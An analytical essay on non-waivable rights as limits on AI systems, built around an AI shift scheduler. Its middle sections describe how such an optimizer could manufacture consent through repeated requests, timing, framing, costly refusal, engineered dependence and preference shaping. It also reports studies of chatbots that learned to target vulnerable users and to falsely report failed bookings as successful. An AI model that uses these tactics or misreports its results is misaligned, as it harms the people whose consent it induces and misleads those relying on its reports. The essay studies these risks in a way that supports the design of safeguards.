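# Non-waivable rights as constraints on AI systems

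## What it means to waive a right, and how consent enters an AI system's limits

A non-waivable right stays in force whatever its holder agrees to. People can waive most rights. A homeowner can let a stranger in, and a patient can agree to an operation that would otherwise be an assault. But a worker who accepts less than the legal minimum wage can still claim the minimum, and some privacy protections also apply even if a person signs them away. Lawmakers wrote most of these exceptions with employers, landlords and sellers in mind.

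The same choice arises for an AI system that pursues a goal within limits set by people's rights. Its designers have to decide what the system does when one of those people agrees to lift a limit. It could check the agreement and go ahead, or it could treat the limit as fixed.

Suppose a firm uses an AI system to schedule shifts for 1,000 workers and scores the system on staffing cost. Each worker has a right to 11 hours' rest between shifts, but the firm's app can ask workers to waive it. One evening, a worker finishes at 23:00, and a colleague due at 6:00 the next morning calls in sick. The cheapest option is to give the shift to the worker who has just gone home, which would leave her seven hours' rest.

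### Waiving a right and giving it up

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished several legal relations that the word "right" covers. One of them is the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee's claim to her wages corresponds to her employer's duty to pay them. Likewise, the scheduled worker's claim to rest corresponds to the firm's duty not to call her in before 10:00.

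Hohfeld's "power" is the ability to change claims and duties. A person uses this power to waive a right when she agrees that someone may do what the right would otherwise forbid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer, whose owner has a claim that puts everyone else under a duty not to use it. She can waive the claim by letting a friend use the computer, annul it by abandoning the computer, or transfer it by giving the computer to someone else. If she only lends the computer to the friend for an afternoon, she keeps her claim against everyone else and regains it against the friend afterward.

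A worker who agrees to a short night on Tuesday has waived her right in this sense, and on Wednesday the firm owes her the full 11 hours of rest again. If she signs a contract never to claim that rest, she has tried to give up the right itself. Some cases fall in between, such as an agreement to short nights throughout December that she cannot revoke. That agreement is temporary, but for the month it binds her as tightly as a permanent surrender would.

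An inalienable right is one that its holder cannot permanently give up or transfer. Its holder may still be able to waive it on a single occasion, although people often use "inalienable" to mean "non-waivable". For example, a patient can consent to one operation, and withdraw before it starts, but she cannot sign her body over to the surgeon for good. A non-waivable right is stricter because its holder cannot waive it even once. If a worker taps "I agree" to waive such a right, her purported waiver has no effect.

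In Hohfeld's terms, the holder of a non-waivable right has a claim but lacks the power to waive it. If a worker has a non-waivable right to 11 hours off, the firm must give her that time even if she agrees to work, but the right need not oblige her to spend it resting.

Some philosophers would object to calling this a right at all. On the will theory, which H. L. A. Hart defended, a right makes its holder "a small scale sovereign" over someone else's duty, and a claim that she cannot waive gives her no such control. The interest theory ties rights to what is good for the holder, so it allows rights that she is better off being unable to waive. Its defenders point to the right not to be enslaved, which nobody can waive even though it seems to be one of the most important rights anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hybrid view, Gopal Sreenivasan's, on which a claim-right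 gives the holder as much control over the other party's duty as advances her interests, so the degree of control would vary from right to right. A will theorist can accept that the firm has a duty to leave the 11 hours alone while denying that the worker has a right to them, so the dispute does not change what the scheduler may do.

### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

The best-known framework for how law treats agreement is Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). They begin with the entitlement, the law's decision about which of two conflicting parties should prevail, and then ask how the law protects it.

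Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it from the holder at a price she accepts, and she can refuse to sell. In the roster example, the firm must ask the worker for her night, and she may say no or hold out for a bonus.

Under a liability rule, someone can take the entitlement without asking, provided he pays a value the state has set. Calabresi and Melamed explain the need for such rules with an imaginary tract of land divided among 1,000 owners. Each owner values his parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in all. A neighbouring town of 100,000 people would pay $100 a head, or $10 million, to turn the land into a park. The sale would benefit everyone, but it may still fail, because each owner has a reason to hold out for a larger share of the $2 million surplus. Compulsory purchase at a fixed price prevents owners from holding out. If a liability rule applied to the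 roster, the firm could cut the night short without the worker's agreement and pay her whatever a court or statute had fixed.

Under a rule of inalienability, the law forbids a transfer even between a willing buyer and a willing seller. Calabresi and Melamed also include rules that only set preconditions for a valid sale, so the category is wider than its name suggests. A rest right that a worker could waive only after taking independent advice would fall under this category. A waiver that counts only if set conditions are met is called a conditional waiver. Calabresi and Melamed add that inalienability limits an entitlement as well as protecting it. A worker who would happily trade some of her rest for a bonus has, in one respect, a smaller entitlement than a property rule would give her.

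The three rules can all apply to the same thing. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement to get her house, the government can take it if it compensates her, and a sale she makes while drunk may not count. So whether a given right can be waived may depend on who is asking and on the state of the person who agrees.

### Default rules and immutable rules

Contract lawyers draw a similar distinction between default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, and immutable rules, which apply whatever they agree. Hudson's 1992 law-review note, *Immutable Contract Rules, the Bargaining Process, and Inalienable Rights*, takes examples of both from the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind American sales law. Under a default rule, delivery takes place at the seller's place of business unless the parties choose somewhere else. Under an immutable rule, a merchant's written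 promise to hold an offer open cannot bind him for more than three months unless he gets something in return, even if the document names a longer period. Hudson borrows a comparison from the contract scholar Randy Barnett, in which the user of a word processor can change the margins but not the program's internal workings.

A waivable right to rest is a default rule in this sense, and a non-waivable one is an immutable rule. When people try to contract around an immutable rule, courts usually just decline to enforce the term. But Hudson also cites an Arizona statute on rental agreements that goes further. If a landlord deliberately uses a lease containing terms he knows the statute prohibits, the tenant can recover her actual damages and up to two months' rent. The statute therefore penalizes the landlord for presenting the forbidden term to the tenant, as well as making the term void. For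 a scheduling app, the counterpart would be a rule against sending the request.

Klass (2012), in *Interpretation and Construction in Altering Rules*, credits Ian Ayres with the observation that every default rule comes with a rule about when it stops applying, which Ayres calls an altering rule. Immutable rules don't need one. Any app that accepts waivers contains an altering rule, even if its designers didn't think of it that way. The app might accept a tap on a notification, or it might require the worker to type a sentence. A careless design might count an hour of silence as a yes.

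### An optimizer inside limits

An optimizer selects actions by how well they serve a stated objective. If the only objective is to minimize staffing cost, a seven-hour night does not count against a roster. Designers can add a penalty for short nights to the score, but a large enough saving elsewhere will outweigh it. A rights constraint is meant to be a firmer limit on what the system may do to a person, one that gains on the objective cannot outweigh.

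*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes taking such constraints from human rights law. Negative rights, such as the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured, protect people from interference, whereas positive rights entitle people to be given something, such as health care. Under the proposal, every AI system would respect an agreed set of negative rights while pursuing whatever goal its owner has chosen. For example, a system whose goal is a clean house needs side constraints against harming people or damaging their property, because it could otherwise keep the house clean by getting rid of the inhabitants.

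Charters of rights are too abstract for a machine to apply directly, so Bajgar and Horenovsky define a behaviour as compliant with human rights if and only if a particular adjudication system would judge it to be. The AI system learns to predict those judgments from sources such as case law, statutes and human feedback. It then blocks any plan whose predicted risk of a violation is above a threshold. The threshold has to be very low, but setting it to zero would paralyse the system because practically every action carries some risk. Riskier plans below the threshold still incur a penalty.

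Bajgar and Horenovsky set the penalty for violating a right at R_max / p, where R_max is the most reward the system could ever get from its task. They describe p as the minimum probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula seems to work only if p is the largest tolerable probability of a violation. A plan with violation probability q has an expected penalty of q × R_max / p. When q is greater than p, this exceeds R_max, so the plan is worse than inaction if inaction is worth zero. With a tolerance of one in a thousand, the penalty is 1,000 times R_max. Setting p to 0.999, as the wording suggests, makes the penalty barely larger than R_max, and the system would then accept a very likely violation for a big enough reward.

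The size of the penalty matters because a finite penalty is a kind of liability rule, under which the system may take the entitlement if the gain exceeds the penalty. Bajgar and Horenovsky want to rule this out for serious risks to rights, and they suggest capping the reward the system can earn from its task. They leave open whether designers can set a sensible cap for every task.

Bajgar and Horenovsky discuss conflicts between a right and the system's goal, between a right and the public interest, and between one right and another, but they give no rule for cases where the person protected consents. Their category of absolute rights does not supply one, because a right that nothing can outweigh may still be one that its holder can waive. For example, no benefit to other patients justifies taking a kidney from an unwilling person, yet a person may choose to donate one. Conversely, a right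 that can be outweighed may be non-waivable. A law could let a firm cut workers' rest short during a flood and still not let a worker sign that rest away in normal conditions.

Their definition does imply an answer. If compliance depends on how the adjudicator would rule, then consent matters exactly when it would change the ruling. A system that predicted such rulings well would permit surgery on a consenting patient but refuse to pay a consenting worker less than the minimum wage. When the system is unsure, Bajgar and Horenovsky want it to choose a clearly permissible alternative or ask humans for help, but they do not specify which humans. If the scheduler asks the worker whose rest is at stake, it is in effect asking that worker to waive the right to rest.

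### The two designs in notation

Let x be an action that would breach person i's right if she had not consented to it. In the example, x is assigning worker i a shift that starts less than 11 hours after her last one ended. Let c_i = 1 if the system has recorded her valid consent to x, and c_i = 0 otherwise. A consent-checked constraint forbids x toward i unless c_i = 1, while a consent-blind constraint forbids it whatever c_i is.

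| Design | c_i = 0 | c_i = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent-checked | x forbidden | x permitted |
| Consent-blind | x forbidden | x forbidden |

The two designs differ only when the worker has consented. For the worker who finished at 23:00, a consent-checked scheduler looks up c_i, gives her the 6:00 shift if c_i is 1, and otherwise turns to the next cheapest person. A consent-blind scheduler always leaves her off the list for that shift, so it needs neither c_i nor an altering rule.

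The record also needs a scope. A waiver for Tuesday sets c_i to 1 for Tuesday's shift and leaves it at 0 for the rest of the week. A system that kept the 1 indefinitely would treat a single waiver as a permanent surrender. A 1 in the record does not make the waiver valid. The worker may have tapped the wrong button, or the law may give her agreement no effect, but the scheduler will still act on the record.

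The consent-blind design does not work as it stands for consent-dependent rights, which are violated by acting without consent. The right against unwanted surgery is one example. Whether an operation violates that right depends on the patient's consent, c_i, so a surgical system that ignored c_i would have to refuse every operation, including those patients had asked for. A seven-hour night is different because its length is the same whether or not the worker agreed to it.

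Let S_0 be the set of rosters in which all 1,000 workers get 11 hours of rest, and let S(c) be the set that a consent-checked scheduler may use, given the consents c it has recorded. Every roster in S_0 is also in S(c), since giving people their full rest never requires a waiver. If nobody has consented, the two sets are identical. S_0 may be empty on some nights, and then the consent-blind scheduler has to leave a shift open or hand the problem to a manager. Otherwise, the cheapest roster in S(c) costs no more than the cheapest in S_0. Another recorded consent can lower the minimum cost in S(c) but never raise it, so it never worsens the score of a scheduler scored on cost. The scheduler can also influence how many consents it gets, because it runs the app that asks for them.

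## How an AI system can produce the consent it needs

Because the scheduler sends the requests, it can bring about a worker's consent through its choices, just as it can make a roster cheaper by moving a start time.

### What a waiver is worth to the system

Let R be the value of a waiver to the objective. Suppose the firm's next cheapest way to cover the 6:00 shift is an agency worker who costs $150 more than the worker who finished at 23:00, so R is $150. A solicitation, a, is one way of asking her. It obtains the waiver with probability p(a) and costs the system k(a). The expected gain is

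p(a)R − k(a)

An optimizer picks the solicitation with the largest gain, and asks nobody if every gain is negative. Between two solicitations that cost the same, it picks the one with the higher p, whatever makes p higher. Some invented figures show the effect:

| Solicitation | p(a) | k(a) | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain notification | 0.20 | $1 | $29 |
| Plain notification with a $40 bonus for accepting | 0.50 | $21 | $54 |
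| Reworded notification, no bonus | 0.40 | $1 | $59 |

The bonus persuades more workers to consent than the new wording does, and it gives them something in return. But the firm has to pay for the bonus and the wording is free, so the system uses the wording.

At these prices each extra percentage point of p is worth $1.50. On a night when no roster gives everyone 11 hours, the alternative to a waiver may be an empty shift that costs the firm $2,000, and then a percentage point is worth $20. So the incentive to obtain consent is strongest when the constraint restricts the system most. k(a) includes only the costs that the designers chose to count. It omits the worker's lost sleep and her annoyance at a fourth message, unless she quits and the score includes the cost of replacing her. If consent could not lift the constraint, R would be zero and no solicitation would be worth its cost.

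Induced consent is consent that a person would not have given without the system's efforts to obtain it. It isn't always defective. Offering a bonus can induce consent, and so can truthfully telling someone that the colleague who called in sick is in hospital. But the formula does not distinguish these from a misleading message with the same p.

An AI system can produce the consent it needs without anyone intending to manipulate users. An app that sends two wordings at random and keeps the one more people accept will drift toward whatever gets people to agree, even if nobody at the firm reads the messages.

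Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would raise the score, and "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive were absent. They showed that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive without changing how the system is scored.

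One of their tests asks a program to predict two random numbers. The best guess for each is zero, but a bad guess about one makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Programs trained in the ordinary way did not learn to use this. The researchers then added an outer loop that trains several copies at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the resulting programs learned to make the bad guess, because the outer loop compares results over a longer period and so selects for behavior that improves later predictions.

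A scheduler scored only on tonight's roster does not improve its score by making workers more compliant next month. But suppose the firm runs ten versions at ten depots, and every quarter it replaces the two most expensive versions with copies of the two cheapest. This would favor versions whose workers had become readier to waive their rest. Krueger and colleagues used toy environments designed so that the system could change its users, so their results show that this mechanism can operate, but not how often it does.

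### Asking again, and choosing the moment

The simplest way to raise p is to ask more than once. If each request has an independent 10% chance of success, five requests have a 41% chance of at least one yes, and ten have a 65% chance. Real answers are not independent, because someone who has refused twice may be firmly opposed or may be worn down. If R is $150 and each message costs $1, the scheduler should keep asking until the next message's chance of success falls below 1 in 150.

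Repetition also affects how much thought people give each answer. Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding assistant approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command, but reject 39% of its plans. The 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe, and plans may contain more to object to.

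Anthropic reports a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is the most obvious explanation for the drop, but some of it could reflect who the testers were, if those who clicked through fastest also reached the fiftieth prompt most often.

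These figures measure inattention. Nobody was trying to manipulate the testers, and they weren't waiving any rights. They worked in an artificial environment, knew that someone was evaluating them, and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to justify a product change that replaced most human approvals with an automated check. Still, a rest waiver on a phone looks much like a permission prompt, and a worker who gets several requests a week has the same reasons to stop reading them. A scheduler that sends more requests would then have more chances to get a yes, and workers would scrutinize each request less.

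The timing of the request matters too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger and similar bodily states change how impatient people are, and that scarcity pushes them toward immediate relief. People also give extra weight to immediate rewards, so they may plan to wait for a larger reward and then take a smaller one when it is within reach. A scheduler could exploit this by crediting a bonus the instant the worker taps "accept", since the lost sleep comes only the next day. It could also send the offer two days before payday. A log of past requests and answers would be enough to find these moments, without any theory of why they work.

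### Framing and argument

The app could describe the same seven-hour night as "covering for a sick colleague" or as "giving up four hours of rest". Kanwal and Tran cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's classic experiment on such framing, in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although the odds were the same.

Beyond choosing its words, a language model can argue with the person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

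The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and to messages of about 50 words, instead of its usual length of almost 300. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

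The number of claims predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up.

The fourth experiment is closer to a waiver, because participants had to give something up. After a conversation, each could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years.

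Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the opinion questions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. In the donation experiment, about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give. Because these effects fade, a system has a reason to collect consent immediately after arguing for it. If a worker then agrees to short nights throughout December and can't revoke the agreement, the record remains at c_i = 1 after her opinion has changed back.

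A shift request is a different setting. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on a policy conversation, whereas a worker at a bus stop at 23:10 may not read 300 words about staffing. A pound is also a small stake compared with a night's sleep. However, an AI system needs few resources to hold a conversation, so the scheduler could hold one with each of its 1,000 workers even if few of them changed their minds.

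The persuasion in these experiments relied mostly on information, much of it correct. Manipulation is narrower than persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence and leaves the person free to examine it.

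Researchers at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The model's covert goal was to move each participant toward one option. In one condition, the researchers also instructed it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group read cards slanted toward one option instead of talking to the model.

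The model could behave manipulatively when prompted to, and it could change participants' beliefs and actions. But how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. A firm that audits its scheduling app by counting manipulative phrases in the app's messages might therefore learn little about how many waivers the app had induced.

Unlike Gemini, which was told to pursue a hidden goal, the models in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had instructions to stay truthful. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions. Another model, playing 20 different customers, chose between pairs of pitches, and the researchers trained the first two models on the pitches that most customers preferred. They did the same with election messages and social media posts. A firm that trained its app on the requests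 workers had accepted would be following almost the same procedure.

Across both models, two training methods and five kinds of harmful content, the rate of harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell under both methods. The changes in the sales task were small in absolute terms. Under one method, the share of Qwen's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. That version of Qwen won hardly any more customers than before, so customers' preference for false claims can't be the whole explanation. The customers were simulated, but in a check with real people, one trained version of Llama won 520 of 925 comparisons against the untrained one.

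### Making refusal costly

A worker deciding whether to consent compares the outcome of agreeing to the outcome of refusing. The system can improve the first or worsen the second, and either change makes her more likely to consent.

Suppose a full night's rest is worth $80 to the worker and the app offers her a $50 bonus for a short one. Accepting would leave her $30 worse off, so she refuses. Now suppose she would lose a Saturday shift worth $40 to her if she refused. Accepting still leaves her $30 worse off, but refusing leaves her $40 worse off, so she accepts. Her choice is sensible, and she may understand it perfectly. Yet she ends up worse off than if the app had never made the offer, which could not happen if she could refuse without losing anything.

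Giving Saturday shifts to workers who refuse consent costs the firm almost nothing, since somebody has to work on Saturday anyway. The app doesn't have to threaten anyone. Workers who lost a good shift after refusing may have agreed more often the next time, and a scheduler that learns from the app's log would begin to assign Saturdays accordingly. A worker may see this as bad luck or may work out the pattern, and her probability of agreeing, p, rises faster if she works it out.

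Smaller obstacles have a similar effect. An app might accept a yes with one tap but ask for a written reason with every no. Designers call such features dark patterns, and *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to the output of language models. One of its categories is language that subtly steers users toward particular choices.

The persuasion experiments provide little evidence of how well refusal works when refusing has consequences, because participants lost nothing by keeping their £1. A worker who turns down her employer's app may have to worry about getting fewer hours next month.

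### Becoming indispensable before asking

An app can also make refusal harder by first giving workers something they would hate to lose. Suppose that in January the scheduling app only handles shift swaps. By June it also matches people for car-sharing, fits shifts around their childcare and advances wages before payday. The supervisor who used to arrange swaps by phone has moved to another job. In July the app starts sending requests for short nights, with a note that "flexible" members get priority for these services. Each addition was useful and the workers welcomed it, but anyone who refuses now puts their transport, childcare and wage advances at risk.

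The system makes an investment here. Let K be what it costs to make one worker dependent, and let Δp be the resulting rise in her probability of agreeing to each later request. After n requests the investment has paid off if

n × Δp × R > K

With R at $150 and a rise from 0.2 to 0.4, each request brings in an extra $30 on average. Services that cost the firm $300 per worker would pay for themselves after ten requests. A scheduler that optimizes for only one night ahead would not make this investment, but one that optimizes over a year would.

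Dependence can also be emotional. Kanwal and Tran mention people who come to rely on AI therapists and AI romantic partners as their main source of support. This is an observation, not an experimental result. If an AI companion asks a lonely user for access to her messages, she may agree because she fears losing its company.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report the closest experimental evidence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed problems such as the temptation to take drugs. A minority had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement of the harmful behaviour. The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot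 learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful wishes while advising everyone else properly.

The same pattern would be hard to see in a firm's statistics. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 workers depend on the app and therefore agree to 90% of its requests to give up their rest, while the other 980 agree to 10%. The firm-wide rate is 11.6%, only slightly above the rate among the independent workers.

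Williams and colleagues had trouble removing the behaviour. Adding conventional safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up as much as three quarters of it. In another setting, a travel assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter such conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models.

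No real users took part, and the researchers designed the simulated ratings to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments don't measure how many real people would reward it. They do show that a small minority is enough to produce the effect. The chatbots were also weak by current standards. Most of the work used a model with 8 billion parameters, although the effect also appeared in models with up to 27 billion.

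### Changing what the person wants

The last way to raise p is to make the worker want to agree. A scheduler might start with nights of ten and a half hours, shorten them a little each month, and award reliability badges to workers who accept. After six months, the worker may see herself as someone who can handle early starts, and she may really prefer them. Kanwal and Tran review research that makes this plausible. People often come to value something more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak, and they tend to act in line with how they see themselves.

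The usual test of consent doesn't catch this. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) explains that in medicine and research ethics, valid consent must be informed, voluntary, and given by someone with the capacity to decide. The worker meets all three conditions, because she knows exactly how short the night is, nobody is pressing her, and her judgment is sound.

Suppose the firm had a perfect test that set c_i to 1 only if the worker was fully informed, under no pressure and truly willing at that moment. It would reject a tap from someone who had not read the request, a yes that rested on a false claim, and a waiver given to save a Saturday shift, so the scheduler would gain nothing from those methods. The scheduler would still gain R whenever the worker was truly willing, and it could still affect whether she was. A more accurate test of present willingness therefore makes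 changing what she wants more attractive relative to the other methods.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes this problem. The standard model of a decision-making system uses a single fixed function to score every outcome, but this paper lets the function change over time. It uses θ for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for the function by which she would score events in that state. The system's actions can change θ.

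In one example, a recommender system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores +100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, three exposures total +100, so converting him is the best policy over any period of three steps or more.

They also prove a more general result for a person who can be in one of two states and cannot return from the second. If the average score available after the change is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy will cause the change over a long enough period. Their systems are scored on the person's own reactions, whereas the scheduler is scored on money. Scoring the scheduler on worker satisfaction instead would not solve the firm's problem, because their result covers objectives of that kind.

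In another of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant, trained to maximize her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Eventually she eats badly, feels content and approves of what the assistant did. She would now consent to all of it, although it would have horrified her when she first made the request.

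Holding the system to a person's earlier preferences can also fail her, because people change their minds for good reasons. A worker who told the firm in March that she never wanted a 6:00 start may have a baby by November and now prefer to finish by early afternoon. A scheduler tied to her March answer would ignore that change. Carroll and colleagues show that a system built to serve a person's initial preferences can even act to keep those preferences from changing, which they call lock-in. Asking again every few months doesn't necessarily help, since a person whose preferences the system has preserved will restate them.

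Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system that can influence preferences. Some permit influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. They also point out that the same mathematical model can describe a change most people would welcome or one most would condemn, depending on the situation it is taken to represent. For example, one worker may have discovered by accident that early starts suit her when she took a shift to help a friend. Another may have come to like early starts over six months of badges and gradually shorter nights. If the app asks them both tonight, both will sincerely say yes, and the scheduler will record c_i = 1 for each.

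## Wage and working-time rights that workers cannot sign away

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 entitles American workers to a minimum wage, and courts enforce that right even when a worker has sincerely agreed to work for less. Suppose the legal minimum is $10 an hour and she signs a contract for $8, then changes her mind after 1,000 hours and sues. The contract is void on this point, so her employer cannot use it as a defence. She keeps the $8,000 she has received and can claim the missing $2,000, normally with another $2,000 in damages for the delay. The employer also has to pay her lawyer a reasonable fee, and the Act forbids the employer to dismiss or otherwise punish her for making the claim.

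### Two releases that had no effect

The rule that workers cannot waive their rights under the Fair Labor Standards Act comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brooklyn Savings Bank v. O'Neil* (1945), since the Act itself has no clause making waivers void. The Court decided two workers' claims together. O'Neil had been a night watchman in the bank's office building, and the bank had not paid him the overtime the Act required. Two years after he left, the bank calculated what it owed and offered him a check for $423.16 if he released all his rights under the Act. He signed the release, took the check and then sued for the damages the Act adds to unpaid overtime, which equal the overtime owed.

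The other worker, Maddrix, had a job in a box factory. He accepted $500 and signed a general release, although he and his employer both knew that the employer owed him more. He then sued for the remaining $276.05 in wages and for $776.05 in damages.

Both men won. The Court called Maddrix's release "absolutely void", even though he knew he was accepting too little. In the notation of the two designs, the Court treated c_i as irrelevant.

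The Court reasoned that Congress had made these standards compulsory because many workers lacked the bargaining power to obtain them by contract. An employer could most easily get a release from a worker who needed his wages at once. Congress also meant the doubled payment as a deterrent. In 1945 the government could prosecute wilful violations or seek an injunction, but it could not sue for unpaid wages, so enforcement depended heavily on workers' own lawsuits. If releases were valid, an employer could underpay everyone and settle with those who complained for only the unpaid wages. The Court added that an employer should not gain an advantage over competitors because its workers were more willing to sign releases.

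Three justices dissented in O'Neil's case. They agreed that a worker could not release unpaid overtime, but they regarded the extra damages as an ordinary private claim, which he could give up if the employer had dealt with him fairly. In support, they pointed out that Congress had removed from the bill a clause that would have made waivers void. The majority replied that, by the same argument, workers could waive the minimum wage itself.

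Neither case involved a genuine dispute about how much the employer owed. The Court left open whether a worker could settle such a dispute, and that question later led to court-supervised settlements.

### Workers who did not want wages

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation v. Secretary of Labor* (1985), the workers, unlike Maddrix, said they did not want to be paid. The foundation was a religious charity that ran service stations, hog farms, a motel and other businesses, staffed largely by "associates". Most of them had been drug addicts, derelicts or criminals before the foundation converted and rehabilitated them. They received food, clothing and shelter but no salary. In 1977 the Secretary of Labor sued over the treatment of about 300 of them.

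The government produced no past or present associate who regarded the work as anything but volunteering. One associate testified that the thought of being paid was "totally vexing to my soul". But former associates said that the foundation had fined them for poor work and had refused them food from the cafeteria when they missed work, even because of illness. Current associates disputed some of this evidence.

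The Court ruled unanimously that the Act covered the associates. To decide whether they were employees, it looked at what it called the economic reality of the arrangement. The associates had depended entirely on the foundation for long periods, in some cases years, and they must have expected their keep in exchange for their work. The witness who found the idea of pay so upsetting had also said of the benefits, "we went out and we worked for them". The associates' sincere belief that they were volunteers did not decide whether they were employees. By contrast, the Court had held in an earlier case that trainee railway brakemen were not employees during a course of about a week, since they expected no pay for it and the railway gained no immediate advantage from their work.

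The Court said the Act had to apply "even to those who would decline its protections", because otherwise employers could use their bargaining power to make workers testify that they were volunteers. Cheap labour at the foundation would also push down wages in competing businesses. The Court therefore did not need to find that anyone had coerced these associates.

The practical result was milder than the principle, because the foundation could count the reasonable cost of food and lodging toward the wage, and if it paid cash, the associates could voluntarily give the money back. A worker who truly doesn't want her wages can therefore refuse them, but she has to receive them first and then decide again with the money in hand. An employer might pressure her at that point too, and the Court did not explain how anyone would check whether she had returned the money voluntarily. A worker cannot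 return a night's rest in the same way, since she cannot hand back eleven hours off after she has had them.

### The British opt-out

In Britain, *The Working Time Regulations 1998* limit a worker's average week to 48 hours, normally measured over 17 weeks, unless she first agrees in writing to work longer. The agreement can run indefinitely, but she cannot sign away her right to end it. She must give seven days' written notice, or longer if the agreement requires it, up to three months. Workers under 18 have separate limits of eight hours a day and 40 hours a week, with no provision for opting out.

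The regulations implemented a European Union directive. The opt-out is still part of them in 2026, even though Britain has left the EU.

Barnard, Deakin and Hobbs (2004), in *Opting Out of the 48-Hour Week*, studied how employers obtained these agreements. They carried out 40 interviews between August and November 2002, in sectors where they expected long hours. They spoke to union officers, employers' organizations, officials, an employment lawyer and the personnel managers of 13 employers. They chose the employers for variety, so the sample does not represent British firms as a whole, and they do not seem to have interviewed workers about why they signed.

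Most of the 13 employers presented the form when a new employee was completing other paperwork. Five of them show how much the procedures and the results differed:

| Employer | How it presented the opt-out | Share opted out | Hours worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car-parts supplier | With other personnel forms at induction | 85–90% | Nobody currently above 48 |
| Die-casting firm | In the induction pack, with time to read and discuss it | 100% | Five or six workers consistently above 48 |
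| Investment bank | As a standard term of the contract | 100% | 60 expected of senior staff |
| Food manufacturer | Two forms, one for opting out and one for staying in | 95% | Most subsidiaries below 48, one at 57½ |
| Car manufacturer | Not offered to new staff, and offered later only after managers had considered alternatives | Under 10% | Varied with sales and new models |

At the car-parts supplier and the die-casting firm, nearly everyone had waived the limit, though hardly anyone exceeded it. The car manufacturer asked for waivers only when it had found no other way to get the work done, and it had few. Its procedure may not explain the whole difference, since an employer that expects long hours has more reason to make signing easy. The food manufacturer gave new staff an explicit choice and 95% still opted out, which suggests that a better form alone would not solve the problem. It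 gave those who kept the limit specially adjusted shifts, which may have meant less overtime pay.

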